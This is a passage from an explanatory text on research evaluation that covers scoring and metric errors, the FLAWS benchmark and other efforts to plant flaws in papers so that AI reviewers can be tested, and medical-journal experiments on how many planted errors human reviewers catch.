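Counting unreadable answers as wrong also causes scoring errors. Human annotators read 110 such answers without knowing the right ones. In 17% of them, the model had given the right answer in words, such as "No", which this rule would have marked wrong. The closest-option rule marked 72% correct, although the models had settled on an option in only 23%. Hasan and Lwowski recommend publishing the share of unreadable answers and scores under at least two rules.

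All five models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Stronger models usually follow the requested format, so a leaderboard of leading models may show no sign of the problem. It can still occur when a model follows the format, because a reasoning model may mention several options before it decides. Of the 13 scoring scripts released with MMAD, 11 keep the last letter they find and two keep the first. For one reasoning model whose responses always contained a letter, this choice changed accuracy by 9.5 points.

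Programs that mark mathematics tend to be too strict. *Checking the Checkers* describes an audit of 226,000 responses that such programs had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. Most of those differed from the expected answer only in language, formatting or notation. The audit also found a program that accepted answers off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, presumably because it allowed a small percentage error.

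If grading errors lower two models' scores by a similar amount, the ranking will probably stay the same. But if only one model has learned the expected format, these errors can create a false difference between the models, as with the weak baselines in some reinforcement-learning papers.

Researchers can check a scoring rule by rescoring the saved outputs with a different rule and reading some of the cases where the verdict changes. This takes little compute because nobody has to run the model again, but it is possible only if the original team kept and shared the outputs. Rescoring can also support a result. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), models ranked differently in Korean and in English, and the scoring program had failed to find an answer in 97.99% of one model's Korean responses, compared with 13.33% of its English ones. The team improved the Korean extraction rule and rescored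 every response, which brought the failure rate below 15% for every model. The team concluded that extraction was unlikely to be the main cause of the different rankings.

### When the metric doesn't measure the claim

A correctly calculated score can still fail to support a claim. Suppose only 200 of the 2,000 test emails are complaints, and the two classifiers do as follows:

| | Baseline | New classifier |
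|---|---|---|
| Complaints found (of 200) | 150 | 100 |
| Other emails wrongly called complaints | 190 | 80 |
| Total errors | 240 | 180 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 91% |

The new classifier is more accurate than the baseline but misses half the complaints, while the baseline misses a quarter. The paper's claim that the new method is better at recognising complaints is therefore doubtful, although every number in it is right. A program that called no email a complaint would be 90% accurate, which is better than the baseline and almost as good as the new classifier. Comparing a method with a program that always gives the same answer is called the constant-predictor check. If that program scores nearly as well as the method, the method's score is little evidence of its skill.

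A common alternative to accuracy for rare cases is F1, which combines precision with recall (the detection rate), here for the emails that a classifier flags as complaints:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

By this metric, the baseline scores 0.56 and the new classifier 0.53, so the order reverses.

F1 can also be misleading if researchers first change what counts as a correct answer. The best-known example is in time-series anomaly detection. A program monitors a stream of measurements, such as pressure readings from a pump, and flags when something is wrong. From 2018, many researchers applied a rule called point adjustment before calculating F1. If the program flags any time step within an anomaly, the rule treats every time step of that anomaly as flagged.

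A pump fault may last for hours, and one alarm during that time may be enough to bring an engineer, but one alarm is also easy to get by luck.

Suppose a recording of 1,000 steps contains one anomaly of 100 steps, and a detector ignores the measurements and flags each step with a probability of 5%. On average, it flags five of the 100 anomalous steps and 45 of the 900 normal ones. The chance that it flags none of the anomalous steps is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. In the other 99.4% of cases, point adjustment counts all 100 anomalous steps as detected because the detector flagged at least one.

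| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous steps counted as found | 5 | 100 |
| Anomalous steps missed | 95 | 0 |
| False alarms | 45 | 45 |
| Precision | 5 ÷ 50 = 0.10 | 100 ÷ 145 = 0.69 |
| Recall | 5 ÷ 100 = 0.05 | 100 ÷ 100 = 1 |
| F1 | 2 × 0.10 × 0.05 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 0.07 | 2 × 0.69 × 1 ÷ 1.69 ≈ 0.82 |

With adjustment, a useful detector can score lower than the random detector. One that flags 80 of the anomalous steps and 60 of the normal ones has an F1 of 0.67 without adjustment, ten times the random detector's. With adjustment, its F1 is 0.77, below the random detector's 0.82.

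The random detector can improve its score by flagging fewer steps. If it flags 2% of steps, it raises about 18 false alarms, and its adjusted F1 is about 0.92 in the 87% of runs in which it hits the anomaly. Long anomalies also raise its score. If the same 100 anomalous steps formed ten separate anomalies of ten steps each, the detector that flags 5% of steps would hit only about four of them, and its adjusted F1 would be about 0.43.

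The same thing happens on real data. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) reports that, on measurements from a water-treatment testbed, random scores reached an F1 of 0.969 with adjustment and 0.216 without it. Adjustment could therefore make random guessing match the best published methods.

Researchers have since proposed stricter metrics. One of them, PA%K, applies the adjustment only if the detector flags at least K% of an anomaly. With K at 20, the random detector in the example would need 20 hits but would average only five, so its F1 would almost always stay near 0.07.

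*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested the replacements on 250 recordings with one anomaly each. Several kinds of uninformative detector got up to 41 attempts per recording, and only the best attempt counted. The table shows the share of recordings on which the best attempt reached at least 90% of the top score from six real detectors.

| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
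| Affiliation F1, which gives credit for flags near an anomaly | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, with K at 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |

All of these metrics work reasonably well with one attempt, but two of them become unreliable when the best of many attempts is selected. The anomalies typically take up only 0.34% of a recording, in a single stretch, so a random detector's AUC varies widely around 0.5 and its best result over many attempts can be high. The random detector's precision stays close to the share of anomalous steps, so further attempts improve it little. The percentages also depend on the six real detectors, because stronger ones would have been harder to beat.

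The check in all these cases is to score a random predictor with the same code as the real methods. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) recommends doing this regularly, along with tests of a perfect detector. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a standard correction that subtracts the score expected from chance:

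corrected score = (score − random score) ÷ (highest possible score − random score)

If a random detector gets an adjusted F1 of 0.82, a method that gets 0.90 has a corrected score of (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

### Errors between the program and the paper

Suppose the email team's program correctly counts 1,820 right answers out of 2,000 for the new classifier and 1,760 for the baseline. The team can still make mistakes when it writes up the results.

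A team might divide by the wrong number. If the new classifier crashed on 100 of 2,000 test emails and the team left those out, its accuracy would be 1,820 ÷ 1,900, or 95.8%, while the baseline's would still be out of 2,000. Sometimes it is unclear which version of a test set was used. Post points out that a popular English-to-German translation test set exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and that many papers don't specify which they used.

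Identical percentages can also have different denominators. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a human check of 200 answers that a language model had extracted and graded. Both steps were right 99.5% of the time, but this means 199 out of 200 for extraction and 198 out of 199 for grading, because one answer could not be graded. The difference is harmless here and the paper explains it, but readers would need to know if the grading figure had covered only 40 answers.

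The table and the text might disagree. If the table gives 91% and 88% but the abstract claims a gain of four points, subtraction shows that there is an error, but not whether the abstract is wrong or the table contains a typo.

The team might also confuse relative and absolute gains. The new classifier makes 180 errors and the baseline 240, a reduction of 25%. Its accuracy is three percentage points higher, a relative gain of 3.4%. The team would be wrong to report that accuracy improved by 25%.

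A number copied correctly from another paper can also mislead when it is compared with one calculated differently. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), which examines 769 papers, describes teams that compared their own BLEU scores with scores copied from earlier work, although different tools had produced them. Some compared a SacreBLEU score with one from another program, and many left out the line of settings that would have shown whether two scores were comparable.

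Readers can catch many of these errors by recomputing differences, averages and percentages with a calculator. If a paper reports a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.60, for example, F1 must be about 0.69. Readers can also check whether a score is possible. On a test set of 2,000 emails, each correctly classified email adds 0.05 percentage points, so an accuracy of 91.03% can't be right. On a test with 30 questions, a single run can score 36.7% or 40.0% but nothing in between.

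A failed check may have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to ask about the result. Hasan and Lwowski give Llama's scores as 0.741 and 0.522 and the gap between them as 0.220 rather than 0.219 because of rounding. An average over several runs can be a value that no single run could produce. Some papers also average the accuracies for each class. The new email classifier is right on 50% of complaints and 95.6% of other emails, so its accuracy would be 72.8% by this method instead of 91%. MMAD's own program averages this way, while Hasan and Lwowski report plain accuracy.

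### Why arithmetic slips are easier to verify

A reviewer can confirm from the paper alone that 91 minus 88 is not four, without knowing anything about email or classifiers. Two reviewers who do the subtraction will agree. A program can do some of the checking, as in the mechanical checks that Zubeldia and colleagues used for numbers. Someone who plants such an error can also be confident that experts will call it an error, though they may not consider it important.

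A calculation error takes more work to find than a reporting error, because the reviewer needs the code or the saved outputs. But if two programs give different scores for the same outputs, the reviewer has a definite discrepancy to investigate.

A mismatch between metric and claim may not produce any discrepancy in the results. Every number in a paper that uses point adjustment can be correct, and rerunning the code will return the same score. The reviewer has to know what point adjustment does, work out that a detector could succeed by luck, and argue that this matters for the claim. The authors can reply that an engineer needs only one alarm per fault. Experts may disagree about whether that is a good reply, since it depends on how the detector will be used and how many false alarms an engineer would tolerate.

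A random predictor can settle part of a dispute over a metric, because both sides can check its score. If it scores as well as a paper's method, the method's score isn't evidence of skill. If it scores much worse, the metric may still be the wrong one. For example, if 10% of emails are complaints, a program that randomly labels 10% of emails as complaints would be right about 82% of the time. A classifier that is right 91% of the time does much better, but it can still miss half the complaints.

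## Which flaws can be planted convincingly?

A wrong subtraction is a safe error to plant because nobody can deny that it is wrong, but it tests little beyond arithmetic. Flaws that test whether a reviewer understands an experiment are harder to plant, because they must be subtle enough for some reviewers to miss and clear enough for experts to accept as flaws. Xi and colleagues tried to produce such errors automatically and in large numbers for their benchmark FLAWS, but discarded most of them.

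### How FLAWS works

Xi and colleagues started with 623 papers from ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose peer-reviewed papers because an AI reviewer might otherwise report a serious error that was already in the paper and get no credit for it. All the papers first appeared online after January 2025, so the AI reviewers were unlikely to have seen the originals in training. The team also needed each paper's LaTeX source, the text file that produces the PDF, because language models edit it more reliably than a PDF.

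GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro separately listed each paper's main falsifiable claims. For every claim, the model rewrote one or more passages to undermine it and explained what was now wrong. In early trials, the models tended to plant superficial or stylistic mistakes. In its final instructions, the team therefore ruled out grammatical mistakes and numerical typos and asked for a conceptual flaw that real authors might make, that a reader could find from the text alone, and that a master's student who hadn't read the paper in depth would not easily spot. Sometimes a model refused to write false science, and the team dropped those cases.

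The team then filtered the errors in several steps. A fresh copy of the same model rejected any edit whose wording gave away the error or that only pointed out a weakness the paper already had. The team also discarded any error that the model estimated an AI reviewer would find more than about 20% of the time. Next, a program searched the paper for the passage to be replaced and dropped the error if the model had misquoted the passage too badly. Another fresh copy, told that a claim in the altered paper had been broken, tried to find where, and the team discarded every error it found. Finally, the team compiled the source files into PDFs, which failed for some papers because of missing files and similar problems.

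| Errors left after each step | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an error against each claim | 9,154 | 4,025 |
| Filtering out invalid errors | 9,105 | 4,008 |
| Filtering out errors the model expects to be easy | 1,722 | 3,373 |
| Finding the passage to replace | 1,358 | 2,971 |
| Filtering out errors the model can find | 632 | 1,560 |
| Compiling the PDF | 468 | 1,287 |
| Choosing one error per paper | 265 | 448 |

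About 5% of GPT-5's errors and 32% of Gemini's survived compilation. The benchmark uses one error per paper from each model, which gives 713 paper-error pairs.

GPT-5 dismissed 81% of its errors because it predicted they would be too easy, against 16% for Gemini. These dismissals account for most of GPT-5's losses, but nobody tested whether the dismissed errors were easy. The search for errors is better evidence of difficulty. GPT-5 found 53% of the errors it looked for and Gemini found 47%, although both knew there was something to find.

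The filters also changed the mix of errors. GPT-5 wrote 2,186 valid errors about implementation, a category that includes training procedures, and filtered out all but 96 of them as too easy. Of the final 713 errors, 361 concern a paper's assumptions and 181 concern an algorithm or proof, but only 42 concern implementation and 19 concern the reported results. FLAWS therefore gives little information about some of the flaws that reproducibility studies find most often.

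Xi and colleagues looked at some of the discarded errors and found four common problems: trivial mathematics, a direct contradiction within the paper, a procedure that obviously couldn't work, and a conflict with a well-known principle of the field. A filter that removes conflicts with well-known principles probably also removes textbook flaws such as tuning on the test data.

### One altered formula

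One of the papers studies cheating in peer review. At some conferences, reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and a group of them can collude by bidding for one another's papers. The paper claims that colluders can get assigned to up to 30% of their group's papers without detection.

The assignment depends on a score for each reviewer and paper. It starts from *T*, the similarity between the reviewer's own work and the paper, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini changed what a bid does to the score:

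original score with a bid = ½T × 2

altered score with a bid = ½T + 0.1

Without a bid, both formulas give a score of ½T. At a similarity of 0.52, the average in one of the paper's datasets, a bid raises the original score from 0.26 to 0.52 but raises the altered score only to 0.36. Bidding would therefore help colluders much less under the altered formula, and the method as described would no longer support the 30% figure.

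This edit is small, reads naturally and affects a central claim. But nobody reran the experiment, so the 30% still comes from the original formula. To catch the error, a reviewer who sees only the altered paper has to judge that a bonus of 0.1 is too small to produce such a result, or remember the formula the conference used. Another expert could accept the bonus as a design choice and the 30% as a surprising finding. Rerunning the experiment with the altered formula would show whether the bonus could produce the 30%, but replacing that figure with the new result would also remove the contradiction.

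Gemini 2.5 Pro missed this error when it reviewed the paper. Grok 4 listed the altered formula sixth among seven suspicious excerpts. This counted as a detection because the scoring checks whether an excerpt matches the right passage, not whether the reviewer understood the error.

### Validity and detection rates

Xi and colleagues manually checked errors from both models in the same 59 papers. They judged 57 of GPT-5's 59 errors valid (97%) and 53 of Gemini's (90%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The invalid ones restated an assumption, reframed a simplification or pointed out a limitation that the paper already had. The automatic filter was supposed to catch errors like these, but it had removed less than 1% of each model's errors.

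Five AI reviewers from 2025 then read the altered papers and listed up to ten suspicious excerpts each, the most serious first. The table shows how often at least one excerpt matched the planted error.

| AI reviewer | First excerpt only | Up to three | Up to ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
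| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

Some of the differences in the last column reflect how much each system reported. GPT-5 and DeepSeek typically listed nine excerpts, and Gemini only four. The automatic scoring gave the same answer as the human annotators in 246 of 253 cases where two annotators agreed on whether a reviewer had found the error.

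All five systems did worse on the errors that GPT-5 had written. These errors may be subtler, or GPT-5 may have filtered more strictly. Even so, GPT-5 found 30.9% of its own errors in the final test, after missing all of them during filtering. A model's answers vary between attempts, and the final scoring was more lenient, so an error that a model misses once isn't reliably hard to find.

The best detection rate, 39.1%, therefore depends on both the filters and the reviewers. Nguyen and colleagues filtered out typos and edits that weren't errors, but not errors that were easy to find. They kept 3,365 of 3,670 planted errors (92%), and in a subset of the papers their best system found 71.6% of the kept errors. That system used a newer model, GPT-5.5, and the papers also covered other fields, so the filters explain only part of the difference. Neither figure estimates the share of natural errors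 that an AI reviewer would find.

Xi and colleagues also tried their method on 100 computer-science papers outside machine learning. It produced 115 errors, and GPT-5 again found the most, 46.3%. Two experts checked 24 of these errors and disagreed about only one.

### The trade-off between subtlety and validity

If a planted error is obvious, every reviewer finds it, so the test can't separate good reviewers from bad ones. Litvak had this problem with his first set. A planted error that every reviewer misses may not actually be an error.

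Ebadian and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of this. They showed AI reviewers a sound experiment plan and an altered copy, in both orders, and asked which was sounder. Human experts then judged whether the planted flaws were valid. The table groups the flaws by how many of three strong models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) chose correctly in both orders.

| Models that chose correctly | Flaws judged by experts | Judged valid |
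|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 52 (66%) |
| One | 43 | 32 (74%) |
| Two | 47 | 44 (94%) |
| Three | 41 | 38 (93%) |

A third of the supposed flaws that all three models missed were ambiguous or not flaws, so a model that didn't report them may have been right.

One reason is that small departures from good practice are often defensible. Another is a selection effect, which appears whenever a planter discards the errors that a reviewer finds. Let *v* be the share of planted errors that are valid, *d* the share of valid ones that the reviewer finds and *e* the share of invalid ones that it reports anyway. After the planter discards everything the reviewer reported:

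valid share of the remainder = v(1 − d) ÷ [v(1 − d) + (1 − v)(1 − e)]

Suppose a planter writes 100 errors, of which 90 are valid. A reviewer finds 70% of the valid errors and reports 10% of the invalid ones. Removing these from the test leaves 27 valid and nine invalid errors, so the valid share falls from 90% to 75%. If a second reviewer is equally good and makes mistakes independently of the first, removing the errors it reports leaves about eight of each, so the valid share falls to half.

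The decline can be less steep. Xi and colleagues filtered severely and still judged at least 90% of the sampled errors valid, compared with an estimated 86% for Ebadian and colleagues. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Ebadian and colleagues let experts answer "ambiguous" and didn't count those flaws as valid.

One way to limit the problem is to keep the easy errors and grade them. Zubeldia and colleagues set the severity of each error before any reviewer saw it. A subtle numerical error might be a difference in the second decimal place between the abstract and the body, a clear one might be two swapped digits, and a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. Detection mostly rose with severity, as it should if the grades are valid. A reviewer who misses only the subtle errors may be ignoring them as trivial, but missing the blatant ones is harder to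 excuse. The grades apply within one type of error, so a subtle numerical error and a subtle mathematical one aren't necessarily equally hard to find.

Nguyen and colleagues instead require evidence for every error. A second language model answers four yes-or-no questions about the altered passage:

- Does it make sense when read on its own?
- Is there something to judge it against, such as a definition elsewhere in the paper, or is it a flaw in its own right?
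- Does the edit conflict with that evidence or bring in a flaw that the original avoided?
- Is the change merely cosmetic, or could it pass for a typo?

An edit stays only if the first three answers are yes and the fourth is no. The hand check covered 40 surviving errors, ten of each type. Nine reasoning errors, nine experimental-design errors, eight equation errors and seven claim errors were valid. These samples are too small for the differences to mean much. Among the failures, some numerical edits had replaced only part of a number and left an expression such as 5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶. Some altered claims were neither supported nor clearly contradicted by the paper.

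Both methods still need people to check the result. Litvak only spot-checked his 100 errors and calls verification the bottleneck. If experts can check only part of a set, they should probably start with the errors that no reviewer finds, since those are more likely to be invalid.

### Five kinds of flaw compared

No benchmark described so far compares leakage, contamination, selected seeds, weak baselines and misreported metrics under the same conditions. Leakage, for example, makes up only 2.8% of the flaws that Ebadian and colleagues planted. The ratings below are therefore inferences from the planted-error tests and the reproducibility studies, not measurements.

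| Flaw | Smallest change | Must the planter rerun anything? | What proves the flaw | Would experts agree? | Evidence that it occurs naturally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | A phrase in the paper or a line of code | Yes, if the flaw is in the code | A corrected rerun | Usually, if test answers or test cases reach the training | Strong: 648 papers on one list |
| Contamination | A date or a sentence about the training data | No for a text edit; real contamination requires training a model | A search of the training data | On the risk, but often not on its effect | Strong for some benchmarks, but no overall rate |
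| Selected seeds or runs | One sentence | No, if the runs already exist | Complete run logs | Yes, if the selection is visible | Some papers admit it; hidden cases are hard to count |
| Weak baseline | One setting, or the choice of method | Usually, to get the baseline's new score | A fair comparison | Often not | Strong: 60 of 76 papers that claimed to beat standard fluid solvers |
| Buggy baseline | One line of code | Yes | A repaired rerun | Yes, once they see the bug | A few well-documented cases |
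| Misreported number | One digit | No | Arithmetic, or the saved outputs | Yes, though perhaps not that it matters | Likely to be common, but no overall rate |

**Leakage** allows the strongest proof that a planted flaw is real, because the planter can measure its effect. In the email example, the planter can delete the line of code that removes duplicates, retrain the classifier and put the new score in the paper. If the score rises from 88% to 91%, the planter knows that the leak inflates it by three points. The same comparison identifies harmless leaks, which the planter can drop from the test. Scaling the features before the split, for instance, would barely change the score.

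Planting leakage by editing only the paper takes less work, but a rerun can't confirm the flaw because the real experiment had no leak. Experts have to judge the procedure as the paper describes it. The planter also has to withhold the original code or change it to match the paper. Otherwise, a reviewer could find the mismatch between text and code without knowing what leakage is.

**Contamination** is much harder to plant in this full sense, because someone has to train a model on the test questions. Oren and colleagues did this with a small model to test their detection method, but an outsider can't add test questions to a commercial model's original training data. The planter can instead edit the paper's details so that contamination becomes possible. Suppose the paper says the language model's training data ended in 2023 and the test emails first appeared online in 2024. Changing 2024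 to 2022 affects no score, but the dates no longer show that the emails were new to the model.

A good reviewer would notice that the model could have seen the emails, but nobody could show that it had, because in this example it hadn't. The planter's record should therefore describe the error as an unsupported claim about unseen emails, not as an inflated score. A reviewer who says the score is definitely too high is claiming more than the evidence supports.

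**Seed selection** can be planted without changing any reported number. One of the example edits in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark adds a statement that the authors repeated an experiment with different seeds and reported the strongest run. Experts would readily call this a flaw, but the reviewer only has to recognise that a practice the paper openly describes is wrong. Without the statement, nothing in the paper would reveal the selection.

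The planter can avoid this problem by training the email classifier ten times, putting all ten scores in the run logs and reporting only the best in the paper. This version can only test reviewers who receive the logs.

**Weak baselines** are likely to cause the most argument. If a paper says that the team tried 50 configurations of each classifier, a planter could change it to say that the baseline was run only with its default settings. That makes the comparison less fair, but an expert can reply that the new method might have won anyway. Similar disputes arose over the fluid solvers that McGreivy and Hakim assessed and over some of the flaws that Ebadian and colleagues planted.

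The planter can make a flaw harder to dispute by choosing the paper's claim carefully. If the email paper claims that its new classifier is more accurate than the old one when both are tuned equally, unequal tuning directly contradicts the claim. If it claims only that the new classifier is more accurate than the old one with its usual settings, unequal tuning might not be an error.

A bug in the baseline is less open to dispute because fixing it shows its effect, as happened with the fine-tuning baseline that Limozin and colleagues corrected. Planting such a bug requires running the faulty code and reporting its score. If the paper kept the original score, a reviewer who reran the code would get a different one and might notice the mismatch without finding the bug.

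**Misreported numbers** are the simplest flaws to plant and check. Changing the claimed gain in the email paper's abstract from three points to four means editing one digit. When a reviewer complains about a number, Zubeldia and colleagues can automate much of the check. One language model turns the complaint into a calculation, another confirms that the numbers appear in the paper, and a program runs the calculation.

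The error is detectable only because the table still gives both correct scores. If the planter also changes the baseline's score from 88% to 87% everywhere in the paper, the claimed gain of four points matches the table, and a reviewer without the saved outputs cannot tell that the baseline score and the gain are both false. A planted number therefore tends to be either easy or impossible to catch from the paper alone. A planter can create a wider range of difficulty by spreading the evidence out, for example by putting the counts needed for the calculation in an appendix.

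A metric that doesn't fit the claim is a harder test. The planter can rescore the saved outputs with a different metric, which takes much less computation than retraining the models, and every number in the altered paper will be correct. In the email example, the altered paper could report accuracy instead of the share of complaints found, while still claiming that the new method recognises complaints better. The planter can use the saved outputs to check whether that claim is true. When the right metric depends on how people will use a system, as with point adjustment for pump alarms, experts may disagree about it as much as they do about baselines.

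## Which errors do human reviewers miss?

Medical journals were planting errors in manuscripts by the 1990s. In three well-known experiments, their reviewers reported roughly a quarter to a third of the serious errors on average.

### Three experiments at medical journals

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ*, a medical journal, had accepted. With its authors' permission, they introduced eight weaknesses and sent the result to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. According to the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), where the results first appeared, nobody commented on more than five and some reviewers missed all eight.

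For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) invented a manuscript about a trial of the drug propranolol for migraine and planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. Reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* found about a third of the major errors and a quarter of the minor ones. Sixty-eight percent of the reviewers did not realise that the manuscript's results failed to support its conclusions.

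The largest experiment, again at the *BMJ*, also tested whether training helps reviewers. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials and sent the reports to the same reviewers over several months. Their follow-up, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), examines which errors the reviewers found.

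| Experiment | Reviewers | Serious errors planted | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee, Gale and Martyn | 221 | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 | about 3.4 (34%) |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 607 recruited | 9 | 2.58 (29%) |
| Second paper | fewer, as some dropped out | 9 | 2.71 (30%) |
| Third paper | fewer again | 9 | 3.0 (33%) |

Journals normally use more than one reviewer. If each reviewer independently had a 29% chance of finding each major error, two reviewers would together find about 50% of them and three about 64%. The real figures are probably lower, because reviewers tend to find the same, easier errors.

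In all three of Schroter and colleagues' papers, reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned people to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were especially poor at finding errors concerning the study's context. This may be because anyone trained to read clinical trials learns to check the randomisation, whereas judging a study's context takes knowledge that the manuscript may not supply.

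### Missed or not mentioned?

These experiments count only the errors that reviewers wrote down, and reviewers may notice others. Trisha Greenhalgh reviewed a *BMJ* paper with eight planted errors, apparently the one in Godlee's experiment, and described her review in a letter to Times Higher Education. She had told the journal that the paper was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller report. By the experiment's count she missed at least five errors, but her review gave the editors enough reason to reject the paper.

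Schroter and colleagues also suspected that some reviewers stopped once they had found enough errors to reject a paper. This can't fully explain the missed errors, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, and someone who recommends publication has no reason to keep quiet about a fatal flaw. Baxt and colleagues saw the same pattern. The 15 reviewers who would have accepted the invented manuscript found 17% of its major errors, while those who would have rejected it found 39%.

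The *BMJ* reviewers in the training experiment also knew they were in a study. Some searched for the papers and found that they came from published articles. A few of these reviewers assumed the work must be good, while others realised somebody had tampered with it and looked harder. Either reaction could distort a detection rate, though Schroter and colleagues doubted the effect was large enough to invalidate their conclusions.

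### What training and blinding changed

After the first paper, Schroter and colleagues gave one group of reviewers a day of face-to-face training, sent another a package to study at home, and gave a control group neither. On the second paper, the home-study group found 3.14 major errors on average, the face-to-face group 2.96 and the control group 2.13. Training therefore helped reviewers find at most about one more of the nine errors. Both trained groups were still slightly ahead on the third paper, about six months later, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for reviewers' initial performance.

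Training had a clearer effect on recommendations. For the second paper, 92% of the home-study group and 84% of the face-to-face group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the control group. The papers' flaws warranted rejection, so almost a quarter of the untrained reviewers made the wrong recommendation.

Cochrane, which compiles medical evidence, later examined ten studies and concluded that training reviewers may slightly improve their detection of errors. Longer education might do more, but the observational evidence is mixed. One study in the Peer Review Congress abstracts linked training in epidemiology or statistics to somewhat better reviews. A larger study of 2,856 reviews by 308 people, described on the physicians' blog KevinMD (2013), found that such training did not significantly predict review quality.

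Hiding the authors' identities (blinding) did not help Godlee's reviewers find more errors, and neither did asking them to sign their reports. Group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1 errors. Blinded reviewers seemed less likely to recommend rejection (odds ratio 0.5), but the confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 1.0, so the difference could be due to chance.

### How far the results carry over to machine learning

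The medical reviewers had manuscripts but no code or data, so the experiments are evidence of how well reviewers catch flaws in a paper's stated methods and conclusions, but not flaws that exist only in the code.

Their percentages, such as a third of the errors in a migraine trial, aren't estimates for leakage or weak baselines either. Schroter and colleagues also chose papers on topics that reviewers from any specialty could follow, such as medical records, whereas many machine-learning papers require knowledge of a particular benchmark or method. If errors of context are hard to find even in a paper that any doctor can understand, an outdated baseline may be harder still for a reviewer who doesn't know the newer alternatives.

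Readers also miss errors that take no special knowledge to spot. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* reports that 260 readers of one clinical trial report missed 95% of its 39 discrepancies. Some were arithmetic errors. The trial report gave a figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient counts for 0.5%. It also gave the change from 1,546 to 1,539 as −29.3 instead of −7. Most readers apparently don't check the arithmetic. Reviewers can also overlook missing information. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

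### People and AI reviewing the same code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gave people code that they could run. The team, at OpenAI, had trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to criticize code. OpenAI paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors explained each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule.

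Contractors reviewed code in which somebody else had planted bugs. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. They could run the code and consult manuals. Even so, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than the contractors did. This result is more impressive because the selection favoured bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed.

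McAleese and colleagues think the most important reason for the contractors' results is that they made fewer comments. They add that the contractors sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved and that some of the bugs were very hard. The contractors were representative of the people OpenAI employed for this work, not of the best programmers, and McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely have beaten the models.

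The models had an advantage, but they also reported many more nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints than the contractors did. When contractors started from CriticGPT's draft and could delete or add comments, their reviews were more comprehensive than those they wrote alone and contained fewer false complaints than CriticGPT's own.

The team also used natural bugs, which contractors had caught earlier in ChatGPT's ordinary answers. Raters preferred the models' reviews to human ones in 63% of comparisons on these bugs, compared with more than 80% on the planted bugs. These figures measure which reviews raters preferred, not how many bugs the reviews caught. The natural bugs were also easier for people, who had already found every one of them, while the planted bugs were harder to find and more severe on average. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of planting from the effect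 of difficulty.

In a further experiment, CriticGPT looked for errors in ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of the examples did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor checked it, and in 24% of these cases agreed that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without a criticism to read, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%. Part of this difference may come from selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

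CriticGPT, an early system of its kind, reviewed short pieces of code rather than projects with several files, and McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs spread across many lines. Researchers have since planted errors in whole papers and experiment plans, but the detection rates from FLAWS are for AI systems only and don't measure how well people would do on the same papers. Ebadian and colleagues gave their human experts the sound plan beside the altered one, which is easier than finding a flaw in a single plan.

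### A cancer test that read its own normalisation

One natural error shows how much a reviewer may need besides the manuscript. In 2020, *Nature* published *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, by Poore, Kopylova and colleagues. They used genetic sequences from a large public collection of 18,116 samples covering 33 types of cancer. Most of the sequences were human, but some appeared to come from bacteria and viruses. The team counted these for each microbe, normalised the counts to remove differences between laboratories, and trained machine-learning models to recognise the type of cancer. Many of the models were almost perfectly accurate, which raised hopes of diagnosing cancer from microbial DNA in the blood.

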